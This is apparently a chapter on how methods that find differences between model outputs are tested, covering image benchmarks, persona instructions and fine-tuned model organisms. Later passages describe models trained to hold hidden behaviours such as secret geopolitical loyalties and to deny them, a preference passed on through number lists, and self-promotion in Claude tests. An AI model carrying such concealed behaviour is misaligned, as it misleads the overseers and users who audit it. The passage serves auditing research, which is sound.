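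For the first test, Jiang and colleagues sorted film descriptions by genre and compared each genre with 500 random descriptions from outside it. For the second, they had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot answers in 13 tones, such as "friendly-and-personable", and compared each rewritten set with the originals. GPT-4o wrote one of the two sets in each of these comparisons, but both sets cover much the same subjects, unlike the sets in the film test.

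GPT-5 compared the top five features with the true genre or tone and gave 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for films and 0.80 for tones. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues gave both sets to GPT-5 and asked for the main difference in one sentence. This baseline scored 0.90 for films and 0.78 for tones. Both approaches usually recover the difference, but these tests don't show that the features work better than a plain question.

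Some of the top features show how the scoring worked:

| Known answer | Feature with the largest difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Action films | action plots and dramatic confrontations | 1 |
| Casual tone | slang and informal speech | 1 |
| Romance films | "will they/won't they" plots | 0.5 |
| Organised tone | question-and-answer transitions in teaching material | 0.5 |
| Imaginative tone | groups gathering to share stories in atmospheric settings | 0 |

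The zero in the last row may be unfair. GPT-4o was asked to make an answer more imaginative and could easily have added storytellers around a campfire. In that case the method found a real difference between the two sets and got no credit for it. The score alone can't be used to tell whether this happened or the feature's label is wrong. Jiang and colleagues found some labels unreliable and rewrote the most important ones when they compared real models.

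### Differences that the labels leave out

Natural sets nearly always differ in more than their labels. Dunlap and colleagues therefore told GPT-4 to put only one difference into each pair of sentences, and gave "Mountains in winter" and "Beaches in summer" as an example of what to avoid. GPT-4 still produced "Men playing basketball" against "Women playing volleyball", and wild horses on American plains against wild zebras in African savannahs. In such cases the description at least includes both differences, and the judge's instructions allow half a mark for finding part of the answer.

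The larger problem is that the two sets may differ in a way that neither sentence mentions. One of the hard pairs contains men in British army uniforms from the First World War and from the Second. Photographs from the two wars probably also differ in sharpness and grain. If so, a method that reported grainier photographs would be correct but marked wrong.

This does the most harm when the unlisted difference is the more obvious one. VisDiff ranks the description that best separates the sets first, and top-1 accuracy counts only that description. Top-5 accuracy is more forgiving because it counts the first five. On the hard pairs, VisDiff's top-1 accuracy is 0.61 and its top-5 accuracy is 0.80. Some of the descriptions ranked above the known answer may well have been true, but the scores don't measure how many were.

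Dunlap and colleagues had people check the labels. Three annotators per pair wrote down the differences they saw and then read the benchmark's description of the difference. On average, they judged 96% of the descriptions correct and 93% the best way to tell the sets apart, but only 76% matched a difference they had written themselves. In at least 17% of cases, an annotator missed the listed difference and then accepted it as the best one. This suggests that annotators overlooked the known answers more often than they disagreed with them. The check did not measure how many other true differences the sets contain.

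The opposite error also occurs, when the listed difference is missing from the images. Dunlap and colleagues found that a web search for "a cat to the left of a dog" often returns pictures with the cat on the right. Other hard pairs contrast Merlot with Cabernet Sauvignon in a glass, and diesel trucks with electric ones. Even with 100 search results for each, people probably could not tell them apart, so a method could be marked wrong for not reporting a difference that the images don't show.

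Sets of images sorted by one label can differ in many other ways, as Shen and colleagues found with X-rays of real patients. They compared X-rays of pneumonia patients who died in hospital with X-rays of those who survived. RadDiff reported more extensive lung disease among those who died, but also more tubes and catheters, presumably because sicker patients get more treatment. They also compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently assigned to White patients with X-rays it had confidently assigned to Asian patients. RadDiff reported, among other differences, different positions of breathing tubes and implanted ports, which Shen and colleagues attribute to hospital practice rather than anatomy. Radiologists confirmed that the findings made clinical sense. If these comparisons had been tests with "lung disease" or "anatomy" as the known answer, the reports about tubes would have counted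 as errors.

Labelled sets can also differ in ways the label doesn't list, so they are better for measuring recovery than for measuring false alarms. A method that recovers the listed difference has picked it out from among the others. But an answer that doesn't match the label may be false or may describe a real, unlisted difference, so a tester has to check it against the images or texts before counting it as a false alarm.

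Testers can reduce the problem by making the sets alike in other respects. ImageNet-R's art and photographs come from the same 200 object classes, and the rewritten chatbot answers cover the same subjects as the originals. Shen and colleagues matched the pneumonia patients by age and gender. The catheters still appeared, because matching removes only the differences that testers anticipate.

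## One image generator run on two versions of each prompt

Testers have more control over a pair when they generate the images themselves. They can run one generator twice and change only the prompt, using the original for one run and adding a few words, such as "with neon colors", for the other. They then label both sets of images with the original prompt, so the images appear to come from two generators, one of which tends to add neon colors.

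Let G be the generator and t′ the altered version of a prompt t. The simulated pair is

A(x | t) = G(x | t′)  and  B(x | t) = G(x | t)

When the testers leave a prompt unchanged, t′ = t and the two distributions are identical. The pair therefore differs only on the prompts they changed.

Two real generators can't provide a pair whose only differences are the known ones. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, gave the same prompts to four leading open image generators and trained a classifier to tell which generator made each image. On new prompts it was right every time. Even when they trained and tested it on images shrunk to 2 × 2 pixels, it was right 85% of the time, against 25% for guessing. People who had to choose between two of the generators averaged only 63%. A difference inserted into such a pair would be one of many, and the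 others would be present on every prompt and mostly hard to see. When one generator makes both sets of images, its usual texture and colour are the same in both and cancel out. However, the pair then has fewer unplanned differences than any comparison a user would actually want to make.

### Building an item of ID²

Dunlap and colleagues used this construction for ID² (Input-Dependent Differences), the benchmark on which they tested CompCon. It has 60 items. The known answer to each item consists of a visual attribute and a description of the affected prompts, for example neon colours on serene or peaceful prompts. An item takes five steps to build:

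1. The researchers, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the attribute and the prompt description.
2. GPT-4o writes 50 pairs of prompts, five at a time. The original prompt fits the description but doesn't mention the attribute. The altered one adds the attribute with as few other edits as possible. In one pair, the original is "A quiet lake surrounded by forest at dawn", and the altered version adds neon colours reflecting on the water.
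3. The image generator SD-3.5-Turbo draws three images for each version, which gives 150 per side.
4. The researchers look through the images to confirm that the attribute appears in most of those from the altered prompts and not in most of the others.
5. They add 200 random prompts as distractors. For these, SD-3.5-Turbo gets the same prompt on both sides, and only the random seed, which sets the noise that an image starts from, is different.

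Because of the distractors, only 50 of an item's 250 prompts (20%) are affected, so the attribute can be at most about 20 percentage points more common in one pool of images than in the other, apart from chance. The gap was close to 100 points in VisDiffBench and 3 points in the earlier flames example.

GPT-4o was also told not to use the description's words in the prompts. For the description "farm animal", it had to write about horses or pigs instead. A method therefore has to work out what a quiet lake at dawn has in common with the other 49 scenes, and can't rely on finding one repeated word.

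People would expect some of the associations, such as red roses with love or bats with Halloween. Others are arbitrary (clowns with courage, peril and leadership) or stereotypes (Hispanic men with crime). The list also associates flames with anger, chaos and strong emotion. The 60 items aren't entirely independent. For example, one adds a woman to prompts about depression, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and another adds an elderly woman to prompts about the same three conditions.

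The expected associations can shrink the inserted difference, because SD-3.5-Turbo may draw bats in a Halloween scene without being told to. This is one reason for the inspection in step 4. A few extra words can also change more than the attribute. One item turns children's television shows into horror versions, which probably makes the pictures darker and changes the faces. A method that reported only the darkness would be correct but would get half a mark at most. Unlisted differences were also a problem with labelled sets, but here they can occur only on the affected prompts.

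Four PhD students checked 20 of the 60 items. Each student annotated ten items, and each item got two annotations. The students first described in their own words what differed between the two sets of images and what the prompts had in common. They then read the known answer and judged whether it fitted the images and prompts, and whether it matched what they had written.

| | Known answer fits | Own description matches it |
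|---|---|---|
| Visual attribute | 40 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Prompt description | 39 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

The students found the listed attribute unaided in 90% of cases, compared with 76% for the annotators of VisDiffBench, so the inserted differences are easy enough for people to see. It is less clear whether people could find them among the distractors, because the students probably saw only the affected prompts. They were asked what the prompts had in common, which makes sense only for those prompts.

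### How CompCon searches

CompCon first looks for the attribute, then for the affected prompts. It takes a random batch of 50 prompts and makes a grid of images for each, with A's images in the top row and B's in the bottom row. GPT-4o lists what appears more in the top row of each grid, in phrases of up to five words. Both rows show responses to the same prompt, so differences in subject matter don't confound the comparison the way they can when a method pools all the images.

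Many of these phrases will describe accidents of a single grid. CompCon therefore checks each phrase against all the prompts, using CLIP to measure the similarity s between a phrase a and a set of images. For each prompt it computes a divergence score z, which is 1 if both of these conditions hold and 0 otherwise:

s(a, A's images) > τ

s(a, A's images) − s(a, B's images) > δ

The first condition requires A's images to show the attribute, and the second requires them to show it more clearly than B's. On ID², Dunlap and colleagues set δ to 0.05. They set τ to 0.2 when searching for prompts and to 0 when searching for attributes, so the attribute search depends mostly on the second condition. With τ at 0.2, similarities of 0.27 for A and 0.20 for B would give a score of 1, while 0.27 and 0.24 would give 0.

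CompCon ranks the phrases by their average score over all the prompts. Since 80% of the prompts in ID² are distractors, even a perfect phrase should average only about 0.2, so CompCon accepts any phrase whose average is clearly above zero. A language model then removes near-duplicates such as "flames" and "fire".

In the second stage, CompCon takes one attribute and sorts the prompts into those with a score of 1, which it calls diverging, and the rest. It then repeats this loop:

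1. GPT-4o reads 25 prompts of each kind and describes what the diverging ones share that the others lack.
2. CompCon gathers 25 more prompts that fit the description. Either GPT-4o writes new ones or a text-embedding model retrieves existing ones.
3. CompCon scores the images for these prompts and records what share of the prompts are diverging.
4. It adds the prompts to its two collections and starts again, favouring the latest prompts when it picks the next sample.

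The final answer is the description with the highest share of diverging prompts. GPT-4o must not mention the attribute when it writes new prompts. Otherwise it could write prompts that ask for a bonfire, which would not help identify other prompts that lead to flames.

Repeating the loop helped considerably on real generators. For example, CompCon found wet streets in PixArt's images but not in SDXL-Lightning's. The share of new prompts that produced this difference rose from 8% in the first round to 52% in the last. By then the description of the prompts had changed from art styles combined with emotional adjectives to bleak and empty urban scenes.

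ID² is less suited to testing this part of the method. The simulated generator A consists of stored images for 250 prompts and can't respond to a new prompt until someone writes an altered version of it. So on this benchmark, CompCon presumably had to retrieve existing prompts, which is easier than writing new ones that trigger the same behaviour.

### Scores on ID²

GPT-4o also served as the LLM judge. It scored the attribute and the prompt description separately, on the same scale as in VisDiffBench. For example, if the attribute was flames, an answer of "a red color palette" would score 0.5 as a partial match. A later section covers how well this judge agrees with people.

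Dunlap and colleagues compared CompCon with three simpler approaches. VisDiff looks only for the attribute. TF-IDF is an old formula for finding words and phrases that are unusually common in one document compared with another, and they applied it to image captions and to prompts. In the "LLM-only" approach, GPT-4o read 50 random prompts with captions of the images from both sides and had to name the attributes and the prompts responsible in a single answer. The table gives the top-1 and top-5 scores.

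| Method | Attribute | Prompt description |
|---|---|---|
| CompCon, one round | 0.60 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.72 |
| CompCon, five rounds | same | 0.64 / 0.78 |
| VisDiff | 0.47 / 0.62 | not applicable |
| TF-IDF | 0.23 / 0.37 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
| LLM-only | 0.08 / 0.24 | 0.03 / 0.28 |

CompCon leads VisDiff by the equivalent of about eight full marks out of 60 when only the first-ranked attribute counts, but by fewer than four when the best of the first five counts. So VisDiff often proposed something close to the right attribute but ranked it too low. Dunlap and colleagues blame VisDiff's errors mainly on captions, which tend to omit small details when two images show similar scenes.

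In one item, the altered prompts added venetian blinds to small dining rooms and living rooms. CompCon returned "striped window blinds", VisDiff "wooden floor" and TF-IDF "natural light". CompCon's first round described the prompts in vague phrases such as "indoor settings". After five rounds, its descriptions were "cozy environments", "multifunctional spaces" and "compact comfort", which are closer but still don't mention a dining room. Across all 60 items, the extra four rounds raised the top-1 description score by 0.05, equivalent to full marks on three more items.

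TF-IDF's score of 0.40 for prompt descriptions somewhat overstates its performance. It started from the attributes CompCon had found and CompCon's sorting of the prompts, so it did only the last step itself. The comparison shows that GPT-4o describes a group of prompts better than a list of frequent words does. This isn't surprising, because GPT-4o's instructions were to keep the concept words out of the prompts.

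The LLM-only approach failed almost completely, and its answers often had nothing to do with the inserted difference. For the blinds it answered "onlookers", on prompts about crowds, spectators and audiences. Dunlap and colleagues blame the complexity of the task. In one response, GPT-4o had to spot the differences within each pair of captions, judge which were most common and work out what the affected prompts had in common. The distractors must have made this much harder. If the 50 prompts were an even sample of the 250, only about ten were affected, and the other caption pairs differed by chance. CompCon's batch of 50 has the same problem, but CompCon needs the right phrase from only one grid, because CLIP then does the counting over all the prompts.

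This result may not hold for current models, which are far better than GPT-4o at keeping track of long inputs. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026), a dissertation that covers both VisDiff and CompCon, repeats the same scores without adding newer models. The LLM-only approach would be easy to rerun with a current model that takes the images themselves as input, and I expect that would close much of the gap.

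Dunlap and colleagues did try CompCon with smaller open models:

| Model that reads the grids | Model that writes the descriptions | Attribute | Prompt description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.60 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.78 |
| IDEFICS (8B) | GPT-4o | 0.56 / 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.71 |
| IDEFICS (8B) | Llama 3 (8B) | 0.39 / 0.43 | 0.46 / 0.60 |

The fully open version beats TF-IDF and the LLM-only approach, but its attribute scores of 0.39 and 0.43 are below VisDiff's 0.47 and 0.62. The paper's claim that it still beats the other methods is therefore incorrect. The drop from the second row to the third is odd, since the language model's only task in the attribute stage is to remove near-duplicates. Perhaps Llama 3 removed some correct phrases along with them.

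In another run, the researchers injected errors by making GPT-4o propose attributes for 25% of the data without seeing the images. The top-1 attribute score fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. With about ten affected prompts in a batch, losing a quarter still leaves seven or eight chances to propose the right phrase, and CLIP gives low scores to the guesses made without the images.

Random errors of this kind are fairly harmless because CLIP can filter them out, but nothing filters out CLIP's own errors. Dunlap and colleagues attribute a significant proportion of CompCon's failures to CLIP's errors. For example, CLIP marked one prompt as diverging for "formal attire" when both images showed it, and another for "glowing red eyes" when neither did. Proposing an attribute more often doesn't help if CLIP can't recognise it at all.

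The benchmark may also slightly favour CompCon because GPT-4o wrote the prompts, proposed the attributes, described the prompts and marked the answers. A method built on a different model might describe the same difference in words that GPT-4o is less likely to mark as correct.

### Oil-painted cities and pop-art forests

Lotfian and colleagues used the same idea to test PromptSplit on changes of style. They generated images with Stable Diffusion XL for three groups of prompts, with 1,000 images per group on each side:

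| Prompts | Test side | Reference side |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | oil painting | photorealistic |
| Forests | pop art | photorealistic |
| Mountains | photorealistic | photorealistic |

PromptSplit should find two differences, neither of them in the mountain images. It returned two eigenvalues much larger than the rest, and the images most closely aligned with them were the painted cities and the pop-art forests. The researchers used the exact version of the method, so random features introduced no error.

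These differences are large. Each group makes up a third of the pairs, so by the formula derived earlier an eigenvalue can reach about 0.33, compared with a limit of 0.05 in the test with coloured digits. Even if a painted city and a photographed one had a similarity of 0.5 in the embedding, the eigenvalue would still be about 0.29.

The mountains are the more informative part because the two sides contain different pictures of them, and PromptSplit has to ignore that variation. The variation here comes from a real image generator, whereas in the Gaussian-mixture test it came from a formula. But the mountains are the only unchanged group, and their images all share a subject and a style, so they leave less room for chance differences than images from 200 unrelated prompts would.

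As with the digits, the test doesn't show that PromptSplit needs the prompts. The reference side has no oil paintings or pop art, so KEN should find the same two groups. Giving the reference side the same two styles, but swapped between cities and forests, wouldn't help much, because the picture already shows whether the prompt asked for a city or a forest.

### Groups of prompts and concepts behind them

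A method can pass the style test by separating three well-defined groups, after which a person looks at the pictures and labels the style "oil painting". ID² requires the method itself to describe both the prompts and the images in words. It also spreads each difference over prompts that may share little more than a mood, and mixes those prompts with four times as many distractors. Because ID² averages over 60 cases, it can show that one method does somewhat better than another, whereas the style test is a single case with a yes-or-no result.

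CompCon would probably do well on the style test. About a third of its grids would show oil paintings above photographs, and GPT-4o would only have to identify that all of those prompts were about cities.

PromptSplit might do poorly on ID². The 50 affected prompts make up a fifth of an item. If Sentence-BERT placed them all close together, the neon colours could produce an eigenvalue of up to 0.2. But Sentence-BERT may well place a quiet lake nearer to a stormy lake than to a peaceful library. If it placed the 50 prompts far apart from one another, the difference would be spread over 50 eigenvalues of at most 0.004 each, and chance variation among the distractors could produce eigenvalues of similar size. A wider bandwidth for the prompts would group the peaceful scenes together, but the group would also include the stormy lake.

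## One language model run under two sets of instructions

Testers can also build pairs of text generators by running one language model twice and changing only its instructions. An instruction can set the language of an answer, steer the answer towards a particular film or give the model a set of opinions, and adding one only requires writing a sentence. But the model may follow an instruction only some of the time, or apply it to questions it wasn't meant for.

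### Two differences at once in SynD5

Zhong and colleagues built SynD5, an early benchmark of this kind, alongside their 675 open problems. Each of SynD5's 300 problems contains two differences, and a method has to report the less obvious one because the user asked about it.

The researchers listed 14 topics, 9 genres and 7 languages. GPT-4 and Claude wrote 54,000 texts, each for a random combination, such as a rap in French about a sports team recruiting athletes. Each problem uses two of these three dimensions. One is relevant to a stated goal, such as finding out how the topics differ, and the other is a distractor. Set A might contain ten English texts and set B ten French ones, with 60%, 80% or 100% of each set on its assigned topic. "Is in English" would be a true description of set A, but it counts as wrong because the goal was about topics. In ID², by contrast, the distractors are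 prompts on which the two sides differ only by chance.

Zhong and colleagues tested their own system with either GPT-3 or GPT-4 proposing the hypotheses. They gave the proposing model the goal and, after the second model checked its hypotheses, kept the one that best separated the two sets. Claude v1.3 judged whether this hypothesis meant the same as the known answer. The table shows how often the meanings matched, followed by how often they were at least related.

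| Model that proposes | Goal and check | Check only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% / 53% | 15% / 43% | 8% / 24% | 5% / 24% |
| GPT-3 | 12% / 46% | 2% / 23% | 4% / 24% | 1% / 16% |

The check raised GPT-4's score more than the goal did. But 27% is still low for texts that differ this much, probably partly because the marking was strict. A worked example in the judge's instructions treats "sports" and "sports team recruiting new members" as merely related, so a method that outputs only "sports" fails on the topic of recruiting athletes. Zhong and colleagues also built a version from New York Times articles, which have broader labels such as "politics" or "arts". On that version, GPT-4 scored 55% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 61%.

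The sets are also small, with only ten texts each. If half of all texts have some property, chance alone will make it appear in at least four more of A's texts than B's about 6% of the time. The system collects 60 hypotheses per problem, so a chance difference can look as strong as a true one that holds for only six texts in ten.

SynD5 is a fair test only for methods that accept a goal as input. PromptSplit and VisDiff do not, so if either reported that one set is in English, it would be correctly answering the question it was built for. The benchmark also hides the prompts that produced the texts, so it cannot test whether a method finds the affected prompts.

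Later tests keep the prompts the same and add an instruction on one side. (Jiang and colleagues' rewriting of chatbot answers in 13 tones is similar.) Some only check whether anything has changed. In *You've Changed* (2025), for example, Llama 3 70B wrote book reviews with and without an extra instruction in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A statistical test then compared how positive the two sets of reviews were. For a test like this, someone has to choose in advance which property to compare.

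### Steering DeepSeek-R1's answers

Lotfian and colleagues ran PromptSplit on a pair in which DeepSeek-R1 produced both sides. They used three groups of prompts and put different constraints on the answers in two of them:

| Prompts | Test side | Reference side |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | horror | action |
| Historical events | Peloponnesian War | fall of the Roman Empire |
| Arguments for green products | not steered apart | not steered apart |

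PromptSplit returned two dominant positive eigenvalues. The pairs most closely aligned with them were answers about horror films and the Peloponnesian War, as intended.

The researchers also confirmed that the constraints had worked by plotting how often each answer occurred on each side. They describe the third group as only "comparatively stable", so PromptSplit had to ignore some ordinary variation there. Otherwise the test is easy for the same reasons as the oil-painted cities test, and a method that ignores the prompts should again find both differences.

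A harder version would be simple to make with text. One group of prompts could ask for a film for a rainy afternoon and another for a film for a Friday night. The test instructions would call for horror for the afternoon and action for the night, and the reference instructions would call for the reverse. The pooled answers would be alike, as in the cat-and-dog example. Unlike a picture of a city, the title of a horror film doesn't show whether the prompt asked for an afternoon film or a night film.

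When answers are this short, counting them can also establish a known difference between two different models. Lotfian and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 to name a celebrity, an American city and a fast modern petrol car, and collected 10,000 answers per group from each. One or two names made up most of Gemma's answers in every group, while Llama's answers were more varied. PromptSplit's top three modes contained celebrities, cars and cities that set Llama apart. Counting is impractical for paragraph-length answers because almost every one is unique.

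### Thirty-six personas

Pope and colleagues used longer answers and differences that could appear in almost any of them. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to answer like a certain kind of person, such as someone "interested in acquiring power" or "a believer in Taoism".

The personas come from an existing collection of 135 traits, each with 1,000 statements for testing whether a model has it. Many of these traits don't show up reliably in open-ended text, so the researchers picked 36 they considered concrete enough. Eight are ambitions, five are interests, six are political positions and ten are religious or philosophical beliefs. The other seven include narcissism, disability and deference to experts.

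The statements are also used as prompts, each of which quotes one statement and asks whether the model would say it. Prompts that quote statements for the same trait form a group called a context. For each persona, one context is about the persona itself and the other 35 are about something else. For example, a model playing a music lover also responds to statements about gun rights, Islam and the meaning of life.

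For each context, the procedure has four steps:

1. Both versions of the model answer each prompt once, in at most 112 tokens, or roughly 80 words.
2. GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each version and writes a hypothesis of up to 100 words about how their content differs.
3. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, reads the hypothesis together with a new prompt and one version's answer to it. Without knowing which version wrote the answer, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. It does this for 80 answers.
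4. A statistical test determines whether the scores separate the two versions better than chance. If so, the hypothesis is validated.

Step 3 uses different prompts from step 2, so GPT-5 can't succeed by describing a peculiarity of the 20 answers it saw. Pope and colleagues measure the strength of the separation by AUC, the same probability that VisDiff uses to rank its descriptions. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.94, and still 0.88 when Qwen applied a hypothesis from one context to answers from the others. By a standard approximation, about 0.61 would have been enough to pass.

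An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then decided whether each validated hypothesis specifically described the inserted persona. Pope and colleagues ran the whole procedure four times per persona with fresh samples, and report these results for the 35 contexts that were about something else:

- on average, 34.6 of the 35 contexts gave a validated hypothesis;
- on average, 65% of the contexts gave one that matched the persona;
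- every run had at least one match.

The last result is the weakest evidence, although it sounds the strongest. If the judge wrongly accepted 2% of hypotheses, a run with 35 hypotheses would have about an even chance of at least one match. The 65% is better evidence, because a method that recovers the persona in most contexts, when none of the prompts are about it, has clearly found a real difference.

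The wording of the instruction probably explains much of the near-perfect first figure. Besides naming a trait, the instruction describes the task as simulating survey answers from people of various backgrounds, directs the model to speak as if the opinions were its own, and forbids any mention of the survey. The original model gets none of these instructions. Pope and colleagues give an example in which the persona is a Hindu and the statement is that same-sex attraction is natural. The original model agrees and adds that as an AI it has no personal opinions, while the persona version talks about the Vedas and dharma. GPT-5's hypothesis covers both changes, first noting that the original model "consistently speaks as a neutral AI".

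So every pair contains a second inserted difference, between an AI assistant and a person with opinions, which is the same for all 36 personas. It acts much like a distractor in SynD5, except that the known answer doesn't include it. A hypothesis that described only this difference would pass the blind test in nearly every context and carry over well between contexts. The judge should reject it as a match, which may partly explain why 99% of contexts gave a validated hypothesis but only 65% gave a matching one.

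### Which personas were hard to recover

Results varied widely between personas. For 28 of the 36, more than half of the off-target contexts gave a matching hypothesis. The table shows some of the easiest and hardest personas to detect. Its last column shows how many of the other personas each trait's own prompts revealed.

| Persona | Contexts that revealed it | Other personas its prompts revealed |
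|---|---|---|
| Wants to influence the world | 88% | 59% |
| Believer in Confucianism | 87% | 62% |
| Politically conservative | 61% | 41% |
| Believer in atheism | 48% | 47% |
| Supporter of gun rights | 46% | 80% |
| Wants to be more intelligent | 43% | 62% |
| Wants abortion to be illegal | 42% | 85% |
| Against immigration | 38% | 81% |
| Against LGBTQ rights | 10% | 87% |

Pope and colleagues offer two explanations for the low figures. They think opposition to immigration and to LGBTQ rights appeared only weakly because the model was reluctant to express such opinions. The other differences in the lower part of the table needed prompts on the right subject. A tester can therefore bring out a narrow difference with better prompts, but not a behaviour that the model refuses to show.

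Reluctance doesn't explain all of the results, though. When the prompts were about the inserted persona, the recovery rate was above 99%. If that rate is an average over all 36 personas and four runs, it allows for only one failure, so opposition to LGBTQ rights was recovered from prompts about it in at least three of its four runs. Evidently the model expressed the view, at least mildly, when asked about it directly. A narrow difference would explain this too, since a person's opinion of LGBTQ rights has little bearing on what they say about mathematics or wealth.

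The right-hand column shows a less obvious effect of a prompt's subject. Statements about LGBTQ rights revealed 87% of the other personas, and statements about wanting a large following revealed 95%, probably because a Buddhist, a narcissist and a utilitarian each have a characteristic view of fame. Statements expressing politically conservative views revealed only 41%. Testers could easily get a much better or worse score for the same method by choosing different prompts.

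They could also do so by choosing different personas. The persona inserted accounted for 81.5% of the variation in recovery, and differences between repeated runs for only 0.7%. The four runs therefore show that the result is repeatable for these 36 traits, but not that it would hold for the 99 traits left out. Those would probably be harder to recover, because the researchers chose the 36 for being concrete.

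### Following an instruction partly, or everywhere

A recovery rate such as 65% depends on both how often the model showed the persona and how often the method detected it. If the music lover doesn't mention music when asked about gun rights, a method is right to report no interest in music. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their figure reflects both how strongly a persona comes through and how easily prompts bring it out. To separate these from the method's sensitivity, someone would have to read the answers and count how many show the persona.

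Counting matters even more when the instruction is meant to apply to only some prompts. Suppose a tester tells a model to recommend a book whenever the user sounds sad, which happens in 100 of 1,000 prompts. The model recommends a book in response to 60 of those 100 prompts, but also to 45 of the other 900. A tester who copied the instruction into the known answer would record a difference on all the sad prompts and no others, even though 45 of the 105 recommendations (43%) fall outside that group. A method that reported "recommends books to people with personal problems" would then lose marks, although it might describe the answers more accurately than the known answer does.

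The model's behaviour without the instruction also matters. If it already recommends a book in 20 of the 100 sad cases, the inserted difference there is 40 percentage points, not 60. If it shows the behaviour equally often with and without the instruction, there is no difference to find. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that measures how often a model shows a behaviour that the user specifies. To test the tool, Anthropic, the AI company that released it, compared ordinary Claude models with versions whose system prompts gave them one of ten odd behaviours. The tool separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the version with the instruction, so the flaw was in the test and not in the tool.

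An instruction's effect on one model can't be assumed to hold for another. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) added different roles before the same prompts and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. The change depended on both the model and the prompt, and in smaller models it had no clear relation to the role.

A model can also adopt a persona's identity without fully adopting its beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B played 15 historical figures, with 25 prompts for each. When the system prompt assigned the role, the model took on the identity every time, but its answers scored only 59 out of 100 for agreement with the figure's worldview. A difference-finding method that reported only the assumed name would be right to give it more weight than the beliefs, but a tester who had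 included the beliefs in the known answer would mark the method down.

A specific behaviour such as recommending books is fairly easy to count. A person or a language model reads a sample of answers produced under each set of instructions, for prompts both inside and outside the intended group. A hundred answers give a rate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to tell 60% from 20%. The measured rates can then replace the intended ones in the known answer.

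Counting can find differences only in behaviours that the tester thought to count. To find out where else an instruction has an effect, a tester could use Prompt Detective, which *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes as a way to tell whether a chatbot is running on a particular system prompt. It collects several answers to each question under two system prompts, embeds them, averages the embeddings for each system prompt and measures how similar the two averages are. Then it repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the two sides and recalculates the similarity. If the real averages are less similar than nearly all the shuffled ones, the system prompts had different effects. Running this test separately on each group of questions would reveal groups where the instruction changed the answers by accident.

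A statistically significant difference may still be unimportant. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) begins with two versions of a question about whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, which differ in little more than the full stops after his initials. With enough samples, an ordinary test detects that Llama 3 8B answers "yes" to them at different rates. If such a small change has a detectable effect, adding a paragraph about a survey certainly will too. The paper therefore proposes testing whether a difference exceeds what a set of harmless rewordings would produce. Pope and colleagues' experiment could use a similar control, in which the original model gets the same survey instruction with an irrelevant description, such as someone who owns a blue car. Both versions would then answer as a person, leaving the persona as the main difference.

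Instructions are still a useful tool because they are cheap and work on models that testers can only reach through a paid service. Pope and colleagues' test involved about 5,200 hypotheses, which would cost roughly $400 to write and check at the eight cents per hypothesis they paid in another comparison.

An instruction can't easily imitate a difference that nobody would think to write down. After the ten factual edits to Llama 3 described earlier, the model kept mentioning Belarus and Albania, and a tester could ask for that only after seeing it happen. Instructions also favour methods that use language models to describe differences. The tester describes the difference in a phrase, one language model follows it, and another has to guess it from the output, whereas real differences may not come from a phrase at all.

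Instructions are also a weak way to give a model beliefs that affect everything it says. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on the same historical figures raised its worldview score from 59 to 87, while the share of answers in which it took on the figure's identity stayed about the same, at 98%.

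## Models trained to differ in a known way

Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, to make those outputs more like a fairly small set of new examples. A model organism is a model that researchers have fine-tuned to have a specific known behaviour, and it forms a test pair with the original model. The difference between the two is in the weights, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

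Comparing models trained to differ in a known way is closer to a real comparison than changing a prompt is. A new release of a language model is often a further-trained version of the last one, and its developers know what they trained it on but not everything that changed as a result. The same is true of someone who builds a model organism. For example, researchers have given a model a preference for cats by training it only on lists of numbers written by another model with that preference. Reading the lists would not have revealed the difference.

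### Making a model organism

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 models in *AuditBench* using two common ways to train a behaviour into a language model. The first is to train the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. They used 3,000 of these per behaviour and mixed in 3,000 ordinary conversations to keep the model normal the rest of the time. The second is to train it on documents that only describe the behaviour. They used 40,000 reports of invented tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown it. When a system prompt later tells the trained model that it is PRISM-4, it behaves as the reports describe.

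The suite covers 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. The researchers used two methods to train each behaviour into a model and two methods to train the model not to admit it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. They tested each model in 50 scenarios written to bring out its behaviour, and all 56 showed their behaviour more than the model without this training did.

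Some builders use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

### Two organisms and a thousand user prompts

Kempf and colleagues tested two difference-finding methods on model organisms built by other researchers. Both methods use only prompts and answers. The prompts were 1,000 messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The original model and the organism each answered every prompt once.

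In the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences within each pair of answers. The method then groups similar differences, and Gemini summarizes each group in a sentence. The method drops any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences point the same way. The sparse-autoencoder method is the one from Jiang and colleagues, except that the reader model gets the prompt as well as the answer. The prompt matters because an answer like "Yes, you should do it" has a different meaning after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend.

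An LLM judge checked the reported differences on 500 new prompts. In the table, frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge saw the behaviour, and accuracy is the share of those prompts on which it attributed the behaviour to the expected model.

| Organism | Method | Reported change in the organism | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
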